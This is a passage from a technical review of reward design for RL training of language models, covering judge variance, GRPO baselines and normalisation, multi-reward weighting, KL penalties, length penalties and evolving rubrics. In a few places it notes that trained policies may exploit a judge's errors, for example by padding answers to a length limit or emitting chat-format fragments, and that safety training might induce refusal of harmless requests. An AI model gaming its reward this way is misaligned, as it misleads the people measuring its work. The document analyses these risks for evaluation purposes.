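*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows formally that a judge's score has no effect on the update when it is constant within a group, just like a format bonus that every rollout earns. If the trainer also rescales rewards by the group's spread, even differences of 0.0005 become full-sized advantages, and the policy learns from what may be noise in the probe.

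This explanation is plausible but unproven. Xie and colleagues measured the spread at the end of training, after each policy had spent 800 steps learning what its judge scored highly. GPT-4o gave the 8-billion probe's policy only 0.506, and one of its answers contained repeated fragments of chat formatting. Saturation may therefore be a result of the policy exploiting the probe's mistakes rather than the reason it learned so little. Measuring the spread at step 0 would help distinguish these possibilities. Spread also can't fully explain the results, since the written judge had three times the spread of the 1.7-billion probe and its policy did no better.

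Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a theoretical reason to expect such cases. They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A model that gives three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order is perfectly accurate, but the rewards hardly differ. Let $V$ be the variance of the reward over the starting policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time $t_\gamma$ needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by an amount $\gamma$ then satisfies

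$$t_\gamma \ge C\, V^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold drop in $V$ makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for both the reward used in training and the true reward it stands in for. The proof extends the earlier vanishing-gradient result of Razin, Zhou and colleagues by showing that when $V$ is small, the higher derivatives that could make the gradient grow quickly are small too.

The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few rollouts. The constant $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The result is a lower bound, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than a very inaccurate one, and that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Both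 results assume a much simpler policy, with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

The theorem also concerns rewards before any rescaling. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, weakens the link between variance and learning, at least when rewards are 0 or 1.

Razin, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B after SFT, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They put all the reward models on the same scale and ran each experiment three times. Rewards from a model trained on the policy's own answers had a variance of 0.630, compared with 0.314 for a model trained only on other models' answers. The second model ranked more pairs correctly on a standard dataset (76.2% against 63.0%) but fewer on the policy's own answers (58.7% against 66.0%).

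After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. One was perfectly accurate but built to have low variance, and it improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. With longer training, gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse, so accuracy matters more in longer training runs.

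There is similar evidence for rubric judges. When Zhang, Li and colleagues had a 20-billion-parameter judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, its verdicts became less accurate in all four settings. But it produced fewer ties, and the trained policies scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Most of these gains were small; the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589.

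### A small scorer for safety

A scorer can be much smaller than the policy. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, used RoBERTa-base, an older encoder model with about 125 million parameters, to score answers while training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the scorer to predict human ratings of politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and it explained 85% of the variation in held-out ratings. The reward was the plain average of the four scores. They used GRPO with groups of four answers and no KL penalty, on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers.

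Safety improved most, from 0.42 to 0.70 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 0.62 to 0.82 for the 7-billion model and from 0.67 to 0.85 for the 14-billion model. The average of all four scores rose from 0.655 to 0.756 for the 7-billion model and from 0.705 to 0.787 for the 14-billion model. For the 0.5-billion model, the four scores average 0.51 before training and 0.65 after, although the paper reports averages of 0.54 and 0.66.

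The same scorer supplied the reward and produced these results, so they can't show whether the policies learned to exploit it. A blind comparison on 100 prompts is better evidence. Three annotators preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model's answer in 72% of cases and the original's in 10%. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had no such check. Every prompt was adversarial, so the tests couldn't show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

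Li, Li and colleagues also trained the 0.5-billion model with a scorer that predicted only the average. Safety reached 0.72, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 instead of rising by 0.04, as it had with separate scores. They conclude that separate scores keep the goals in balance. This is doubtful, because with equal weights both scorers estimate the same number. They report no repeated runs, so the difference could be noise.

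### Validating a judge on the policy's own rollouts

Agreement on a fixed dataset is a poor basis for choosing a judge, because the dataset's answers may be very different from the policy's. The following checks use the policy's answers.

1. Take 8 rollouts for each of 100 prompts from the sample used to measure the starting policy. Score them with every candidate judge and the full reward formula. With 7.5 criteria per prompt, this takes 6,000 verdicts per judge, about 3% of the number in Xie and colleagues' run.
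2. Measure the spread within groups on a common scale. Count the groups in which all rewards are equal or nearly at the maximum, and the share of tied pairs. Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. This group still produces an update, but 15 of its 28 pairs are tied.
3. Have people label a few hundred of the verdicts without seeing the judge's. Calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, because a judge that always says "Yes" can still have a high overall accuracy. Also check how often it ranks two rollouts from the same group correctly.
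4. Repeat some calls five times, then try stricter and more lenient instructions. If the verdicts often change, part of the spread in step 2 is noise.
5. Compare reward with answer length. One judge that Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested, with 120 billion parameters, trained a policy that hit a limit of 4,000 characters in 97% of its answers, compared with 4% before training.
6. Train briefly with the two most promising judges, using at least three seeds each, and score the policies with a different judge and some blind human comparisons.
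7. During the main run, log the share of groups with no spread from the first step, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on new rollouts from later checkpoints, and refit or replace the judge if its errors have grown.

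## Turning rewards into updates: the subtracted baseline

The same rewards can produce different policy updates depending on how the trainer converts them into advantages. Most trainers subtract a baseline, and many also divide by the spread of the rewards in the group.

### What subtracting a baseline changes

Training follows the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest. The trainer estimates it from sampled answers, using

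$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable. Now subtract from every reward a number $b(x)$ that may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. On average, the subtracted part contributes

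$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y|x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting the baseline therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Liu, Chen and colleagues derive the same result token by token, which shows that the baseline for a token may also depend on the tokens before it.

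The baseline does change the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a policy has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5, and one adjustable number, the log-odds of the first answer. The first answer earns a reward of 11 and the second earns 10. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second, so one sample gives an estimate of either 5.5 or −5. These average to the true gradient, 0.25, but each is far from it. If we first subtract the average reward, 10.5, from each reward, both answers give exactly 0.25.

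The average reward is not always the best baseline. If the same policy chose the first answer 90% of the time, and the rewards were 1 for that answer and 0 for the other, subtracting the average of 0.9 would raise the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.03 to 0.24. Subtracting 0.1 would remove the noise entirely. In general, the best baseline is an average that weights each reward by the squared length of its gradient. Finding these lengths for a language model takes a lot of compute, so trainers use an estimate of the plain average reward instead.

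### Four ways to estimate the average reward

| Baseline | Computed from | Independent of the scored answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Value model | The prompt and the tokens so far | Yes, for the next token |
| Group mean | All G rewards in the group | No |
| Leave-one-out mean | The other G − 1 rewards | Yes |
| Running average | Rewards from earlier batches | Yes |

A value model can change its prediction in the middle of an answer, for instance after a mistake that makes success unlikely. It needs only one rollout per prompt, but Tattersall (2026) notes in the master's thesis *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models* that a value network as large as the policy doubles the memory needed for training. The value model's predictions are also often noisy when rewards are rare.

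A running average takes almost no compute, but it subtracts the same baseline for easy and hard prompts. If the average is 0.5, nearly every answer to an easy prompt gets +0.5 and nearly every answer to a hard one gets −0.5. These advantages are correct on average but contain a lot of noise that a separate baseline for each prompt would remove.

The group mean adapts to each prompt but breaks the independence condition, because the mean includes the reward of the answer being scored. A correct answer raises the baseline that the trainer subtracts from it. The leave-one-out mean, used in a method called RLOO, avoids this by averaging only the other rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the two differ only by a constant factor:

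$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j\right)$$

Subtracting the group mean therefore shrinks the expected gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its true value, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives. With eight rollouts, the expected gradient is 12.5% too small but points in the right direction. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference, so the choice between these two baselines matters very little.

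### A group of eight

Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a much larger effect. Each cell below gives the advantage of a rewarded answer, then that of an unrewarded one.

| Rewards in the group | Minus group mean | Minus leave-one-out mean | Minus group mean, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, seven wrong | 0.875, −0.125 | 1, −0.143 | 2.65, −0.38 |
| Four correct, four wrong | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.571, −0.571 | 1, −1 |
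| All wrong, one format bonus of 0.1 | 0.0875, −0.0125 | 0.1, −0.0143 | 2.65, −0.38 |

With one correct answer, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65. Some trainers divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when they compute the variance, which gives 2.47 for the correct answer and −0.35 for each wrong one, the figures in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026).

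In the last row, a wrong answer with the right tags gets the same advantage as the only correct answer in the first row. The bonus is a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, but the standard deviation is also a tenth as large, so dividing by it cancels the difference. Making the bonus smaller wouldn't change this advantage. *LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weight of a length reward cancels in the same way whenever all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong.

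This matters most for weak policies, which often produce groups with no correct answer. In those groups, a side reward alone determines the update, and the update is still full size. A policy that never succeeds learns only from the side reward.

### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues object that the division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. They call this a difficulty bias and leave the division out of their version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right").

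It's easy to overstate this bias. *What Broke & Why* describes GRPO as putting the most emphasis on groups that split 7–1 and the least on even splits. That is true of the largest single advantage but not of the group's whole update. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick prove that a group's update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and wrong answers. Without the division, $\sigma^2$ replaces $\sigma$. If the difference between the two gradients is equally large in both cases, an even split produces an update 1.5 times as large as a 7–1 split with the division, and 2.3 times as large without it. So the division narrows the gap without reversing it.

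The two versions also maximise different objectives. Training without the division maximises the average success rate $p$, while training with it and with very large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Its slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a one-point gain on a prompt solved 5% or 95% of the time counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain on a prompt solved half the time.

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates measured from 64 Llama-3.1-8B answers per problem. With very large groups, the division would raise the share of the total update from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, that share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because such prompts seldom produce a group with both correct and wrong answers. The difficulty bias is therefore modest at the group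 sizes that small-model projects usually use.

The extra weight can also be useful. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But the simulation gave each prompt its own one-parameter policy, so learning on one prompt could not affect another. Part of the difference may come from step size. The standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards is never more than 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update unless the trainer lowers the learning rate. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that removing the division shrinks the advantage of a lone success nearly threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. A fair comparison would therefore tune the learning rate separately for each version.

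The division also makes the update independent of the reward's units, which helps with a learned reward model, whose scores may be widely spread on some prompts and tightly bunched on others. The drawback, as the saturated 8-billion-parameter probe illustrated, is that the division enlarges differences that are only noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* adds that the signs of the resulting advantages are then largely due to chance.

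There is little experimental evidence on the effect of dividing by the standard deviation alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Accuracy was similar, but wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. However, Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length. In GRPO, that division gives each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token answer. Removing it is the more likely reason for the shorter answers, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the standard deviation.

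A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which Liu, Chen and colleagues describe as the usual practice elsewhere in reinforcement learning. Each group then counts in proportion to its share of the variance in the rewards. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.3, the lone format bonus gets an advantage of 0.29 instead of 2.65. This doesn't help if the policy fails on every prompt, because the format bonus is then the only source of variance in the whole batch.

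### Several rewards in one update

When a reward has several terms, most trainers add them up and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can erase differences between answers. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards. If one rollout fails both, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one or both. The paper's method normalises each reward within the group first, adds the results and then rescales them across the batch. Before that last step, passing both gives twice the advantage of passing one.

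GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward. In the group with no correct answers, a format term with a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.265 and −0.038 before the batch rescaling, a tenth of what it contributes when the trainer normalises the total. But if the 0.1 is part of the format reward, the normalisation cancels it in every group, including those with correct answers, so a rare format success counts as much as an equally rare correct answer.

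Liu, Dong and colleagues tested the methods on tool calling, where the model must write correctly formatted requests to outside programs. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with groups of four. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
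| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, total normalised | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, total without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, each reward normalised | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, total normalised | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, each reward normalised | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Normalising each reward separately adds 2.6 points of accuracy for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one. The scores are averages over five runs, which is better evidence than most comparisons of this kind offer, but the final scores are reported without the spread between runs, so the 1.7 points could be noise.

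Without dividing by the standard deviation, none of the five runs learned the format (0%), although accuracy rose almost as much as with the division. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. Another likely factor is that the format reward has a small range compared with the correctness reward. The division enlarges format differences in groups where correctness hardly varies. This effect makes a lone format bonus risky, but here the model needed it to learn the format.

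The mathematics results are less favourable to GDPO than the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms" GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained three reasoning models with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Model | Before training | Total normalised | Each reward normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
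| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Both methods made answers far shorter and lowered accuracy on this test, though GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, lowered it less. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods were within a point of each other for the 4-billion and 7-billion models, with GRPO ahead about as often as GDPO. For the 1.5-billion model, GDPO was ahead on all five benchmarks.

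Both methods reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell. Halving the weight on length barely changed this for the 7-billion-parameter model. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Training with this rule and separate normalisation raised accuracy on AIME from 55.4% to 57.7% and cut the share of answers over the length limit from 85.6% to 12.3%. The rule suits length rewards better than format rewards, because a checker often can't recognise a correct answer until the format is right.

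Separate normalisation also leaves real conflicts between rewards in place, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Disagree*. They instead compute new weights for each group, giving less weight to rewards that rank the answers in the same way. Their 4-billion-parameter video model wrote 13% to 39% fewer tokens, with accuracy close to that achieved with carefully hand-tuned weights. The main benefits are therefore less tuning and shorter answers, not higher accuracy.

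### Groups with nothing to compare

Scaling cannot make an uninformative group useful. Bay and Yearick estimate that, for Llama-3.1-8B on Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would be uninformative. The share can rise during training as the policy learns to solve more prompts on every attempt.

DAPO, ByteDance's 2025 method, discards these groups and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. If 44% of groups are uninformative, this takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts per update. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO's resampling learned fastest per step but needed 3.5 times the rollouts, so it is unclear whether it has an advantage for the same number of rollouts.

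Discarding groups also biases the baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the mean of the remaining groups overestimates the success rate on hard prompts and underestimates it on easy ones. If the true rate is 5%, for example, mixed groups of eight have a mean of about 15%. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this. The practical effect is limited, because the discarded groups would have added nothing to the reward part of the update. Leaving them out changes the size of a prompt's average update but not its direction.

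Another way to create a comparison, examined in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), is to add made-up samples with zero reward to groups in which every answer is correct. With eight correct answers, adding one zero gives each real answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives it 0.97. The paper finds that larger advantages did not lead to better performance, so the number of added samples needs tuning.

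Uninformative groups can harm training if it includes a KL penalty. The penalty still applies to them, so their only effect is to pull the policy back towards the reference model. Tattersall tested a fix that sets the penalty to zero for those groups only.

The thesis trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply numbers of two to five digits, using groups of eight, a reward of +1 or −1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.01. Each run lasted 24 hours on one GPU. In the ordinary GRPO run, 6,952 of 11,840 groups (58.7%) were uninformative, and accuracy on the harder problems fell to zero more than halfway through the run, then recovered. The table shows final accuracy on 100 problems of each size. The training problems included no six-digit numbers.

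| Digits | Before training | GRPO | Penalty off for uninformative groups | DAPO | Penalty off, adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 30% | 91% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 0% | 72% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| 5 × 5 | 0% | 24% | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 6 × 3 | 1% | 64% | 78% | 66% | 80% |

Turning off the penalty for uninformative groups raised accuracy on the five-digit problems from 24% to 60%, even though that run processed fewer prompts in its 24 hours. The difference is much too large to come from the choice of 100 test problems. But each column is a single run, and the ordinary run had a collapse that might not happen with another seed.

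The explanation is also less certain than the result. Turning the penalty off for 58.7% of groups lowers its average strength about as much as reducing the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.004 everywhere. Tattersall didn't test that lower coefficient, so the gain may come from a weaker penalty rather than a selective one. The DAPO run had no penalty and did worse than the run with the selective penalty, but it also changed the clipping range, penalised long answers and used eight mixed groups per update instead of 32 groups of any kind. Requiring 32 mixed groups per update made early updates so infrequent that the model hardly learned. With a reliable checker, the simplest option is to try a run without any penalty first, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did.

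The adaptive sampler in the last column is designed to avoid generating uninformative groups. It keeps a running score for each combination of digits and draws more prompts from combinations with high scores. The score is highest when half the answers in a group are correct. Every combination keeps at least a 2% chance of selection, so the policy still trains on some problems that it has mastered or can't yet solve. The run processed 12,160 prompts, compared with 9,920 under uniform sampling, probably because it spent less time on long failed attempts at hard problems. Its nine-point lead on the five-digit problems could easily be noise, but the sampler adds almost no overhead and needs only a training set that can be divided into categories of different difficulty.

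## Keeping the reward fixed or changing it during training

A static reward makes a run easier to interpret. If the average reward on the same prompts rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the policy must have changed, because the scoring stayed the same. The trainer can also compare runs with different learning rates on the same scale. If the answers start to fill with comment markers, the trainer can rescore saved answers to find which reward term raises their scores. A dynamic reward loses some of this interpretability, so it is worth using only if it produces better policies.

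### How a fixed rubric stops teaching

Suppose a rubric with three equally weighted criteria is used to score a group of eight answers. No answer meets the first criterion, four meet the second and all eight meet the third. For a pass rate of $p$, the variance of the verdicts is $p(1-p)$, which is 0, 0.25 and 0 for the three criteria, so only the second affects the advantages. Once the policy always meets the second criterion, every answer scores 2/3 and learning stops, although the first criterion is still unmet.

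*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such criteria are by sampling answers to 1,300 prompts from two models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every answer in the sampled group, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. The weights that people had given the criteria were almost unrelated to how much the answers varied on them. Some of the unmet criteria can probably be met, but too rarely to show up in the sampled group. The measurements were taken before any training on the rubrics, so much of the mismatch is there from the start.

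### Timetables and adaptive length penalties

The simplest dynamic reward follows a fixed schedule, such as lowering a format bonus from 0.1 to zero over the first 200 steps. The policy can't influence the schedule, so two runs that share it use the same reward function at the same step.

The weakness of a preset timetable is that it keeps changing the reward whether or not the policy has adapted. In *SmartThinker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluated models from ThinkPrune, which tightens the limit on answer length in stages. As the limit went from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on three maths benchmarks fell from 61.0% to 59.7% to 56.9%.

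Hu and colleagues instead compute a length target from each group of eight answers. Let all the answers have mean length $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and the correct ones $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If both sets of lengths follow a normal distribution and the correct ones vary less, the length with the highest chance of success is

$$l^* = \mu_2 - (\mu_1 - \mu_2)\,\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}$$

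Suppose the lengths of all answers have a mean of 3,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000, while those of the correct answers have a mean of 2,500 and a standard deviation of 500. The target length is then 2,333 tokens, and only correct answers longer than that lose reward. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the normal distribution is an idealisation. Estimates based on two or three correct answers are also very rough. If only one answer is correct, the target equals its length, so it is not penalised.

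The penalty per token also changes. The method uses the largest value that leaves no correct answer with a negative advantage. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and exceed the target by 0, 0, 200 and 600 tokens. The penalty is 0.001 per token, the rewards of the correct answers are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and the group's mean reward is 0.4, so the longest correct answer has an advantage of zero. A fixed penalty of 0.002 would give that answer a reward of −0.2, less than the 0 a wrong answer gets. If all eight answers are correct, the adaptive penalty is zero, so the policy doesn't learn to be brief from the easiest prompts.

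The table shows averages over the three maths benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 9,980 |
| Fixed penalty coefficient | 57.5% | 3,644 |
| ThinkPrune, 4,000-token limit | 61.0% | 4,802 |
| Adaptive target and penalty | 61.9% | 5,169 |

The adaptive reward halved the length without lowering accuracy, but it isn't clear that the reward had to be adaptive. The fixed coefficient produced much shorter answers, so it may have been too large, and a smaller one might have matched the adaptive result. ThinkPrune's fixed 4,000-token limit came within a point of the adaptive reward's accuracy with slightly shorter answers, although ThinkPrune used different training problems. Hu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and two of the three benchmarks are small.

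### Weights that follow the contrast within a group

Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, keeps the criteria fixed and changes their weights during training. Each criterion for each prompt has a factor that starts at 1. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion for all 16 answers to a prompt.
2. For each criterion, the trainer takes the standard deviation of the verdicts and divides it by the weighted average for criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style.
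3. The trainer moves this ratio halfway towards 1 and clips it to between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. The stored factor moves a fifth of the way towards the result.
5. When the prompt next comes up, the trainer multiplies each human weight by its factor. It then rescales the weights so that every category counts equally, and scores all 16 answers with them.

For the three criteria above, the factors after one update are 0.93, 1.10 and 0.93. If the verdicts stayed the same, the factors would approach 0.67, 1.5 and 0.67, and the second criterion's share of the weight would rise from 33% to 53%.

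In that example, the new weights would not change training. The two constant criteria cancel when the trainer subtracts the group's mean, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the larger scale of the third. The advantages are +1 and −1 under either set of weights. Tyagi and colleagues report that reweighting widens the spread of rewards by 25% to 37% before this division, but the division removes part of that increase. Reweighting also cannot help a group whose answers agree on every criterion.

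The weights do matter when several criteria vary, but their effect is not always desirable. In the earlier example, the policy rarely meets an essential item and meets an important item half the time. Under fixed weights, the important item adds about twice as much spread to the reward as the essential item. With POW3R's long-run factors, and both items in one category, it adds four times as much. The method therefore shifts training further towards what the policy can already do half the time.

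High variance can also come from errors by the judge, and POW3R would then give weight to noise. The training judge, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed with a stronger reference judge on 91.4% of verdicts. If the other 8.6% were random errors, a criterion that no answer meets would have a standard deviation of 0.28, more than half that of a criterion that truly splits the group.

Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with two static rewards, the plain weighted sum and a version that gives each category equal weight. They used HealthBench and 10,000 image questions of their own. All the policies were instruction-tuned, and each score is the average of three runs.

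| Policy and test | Before | Weighted sum | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

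This is a fairly good comparison. POW3R needs no extra judge calls because it reuses the verdicts. The final test used the original weights on the image questions and the official scoring script on HealthBench, with a larger judge from the same family. POW3R's lead over the weighted sum averages 2.2 points, but 1.0 of those comes from equal categories, which are static, so the fair measure of the dynamic part is the remaining 1.2 points. POW3R was ahead in all six rows, which would happen by chance one time in 64 if the two rewards were equally good. On six outside benchmarks for the image models, it was never more than 0.8 points ahead of equal categories.

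The claim that POW3R reaches the same score in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps is harder to accept. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the POW3R run passed 50% on the validation questions by step 249, when the run with the equal-category reward was still below 46%. But each POW3R factor applies to only one prompt and has no effect until that prompt comes up again. The published batch settings allow at most 32 prompts per step, so by step 249 training had not finished its first pass over the 8,000 prompts, and the two rewards should still have been identical. Either the runs differed from the description, or two runs with the same reward can be more than 4 points apart, which would make a final difference of about one point hard to trust.

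### New criteria drawn from current answers

Reweighting can't add missing criteria. According to *EvoRubrics*, OnlineRubrics (2025) has a strong outside model compare pairs of current answers at each step and write the differences as new criteria. The method then removes duplicates and adds the rest to a growing pool. According to *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), DR Tulu (2025), a system for long research reports, keeps the criteria that best separate the current batch of answers.

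Wu and colleagues argue that such methods lose too much information from earlier steps, because each edit depends only on the latest answers. In their system, a 120-billion-parameter model reviews each step's rollouts for rubric criteria that are faulty or being exploited. GPT-5.1 then summarises the reviews, searches the records of earlier steps and edits the rubric. It can add, reword, delete, merge, split or reweight criteria, or leave them unchanged.

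They also ran the most informative control among these studies, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times with one rubric for all prompts in a domain and changing only how the rubric developed. For the third row, they took the final rubric from a completed adaptive run and kept it fixed throughout a new run.

| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, frozen | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
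| Edited without past records | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final version, frozen | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Edited with past records | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Over all seven benchmarks, the frozen final rubric achieves 86% of the changing rubric's gain over the frozen first version. The last two rows differ by at most 0.4 points, while repeated tests of a single trained model had a standard deviation of about one point on these three benchmarks. So the benefit comes almost entirely from better criteria, with little sign that the policy needs different criteria at different stages. Updating the rubric every eight steps instead of every step also made little difference.

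The reviews and edits that improved the criteria used about 2.7 million tokens per step, or roughly 1.1 billion over 400 steps. Running them in the background added about 5% to the training time, compared with 92% when training waited for each edit. Producing a final rubric to freeze takes one such run, but later runs can reuse the rubric.

### A rubric writer trained alongside the policy

*EvoRubrics* trains the model that writes the criteria. The policy and this rubric writer share one 4B or 8B Qwen3 model but have separate LoRA adapters. Both start from SFT on answers by DeepSeek-R1.

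1. The policy writes four answers to a medical prompt, and the rubric writer produces four rubrics for it.
2. A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer with every rubric, which gives 16 scores.
3. Each answer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics.
4. Each rubric's reward has four equal parts: the spread of the scores it gives, the variety of its criteria, its similarity to a rubric written by experts, and how much the answers improve by the experts' criteria when the policy revises them with the rubric as a guide.
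5. GRPO updates the two adapters separately.

The spread term pushes the writer towards criteria that still distinguish between the answers, and the expert rubric is meant to stop it from choosing arbitrary ones.

Rubric-ARM (2026) also trains its rubric writer, but on human preference data. *EvoRubrics* criticises it for not linking the rubrics explicitly to the policy's progress.

The table gives the share of available points earned on HealthBench's hard questions. For the smaller model, it also gives the share of instructions in FollowBench, a non-medical benchmark, for which the answer satisfied every constraint.

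| Training | 4B, HealthBench | 4B, FollowBench | 8B, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 47.8% | 25.9% |
| SFT only | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.3% |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.8% | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| OnlineRubrics | 8.0% | 23.7% | 37.7% |
| Trained rubric writer | 36.6% | 53.9% | 42.3% |

The trained writer beats the fixed rubrics by 8.9 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and by 3.9 on the 8-billion one. The test rubrics are fixed and written by experts, which is a strength, but the same judge scored both training and test answers, and every experiment ran only once. With OnlineRubrics, the 4-billion model scored far below its untrained version, while the 8-billion model nearly matched the result with expert rubrics. At least one of these runs probably failed for reasons unrelated to the method.

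The static control also had fewer resources. By the paper's count, the trained writer needs 20 judge calls per prompt and the fixed rubric needs four. Training the writer took 60.5 hours for 500 steps, against 33.9 for the fixed rubric, with half as many prompts in each step. A fairer control would have used the extra calls on larger groups scored with the expert rubrics.

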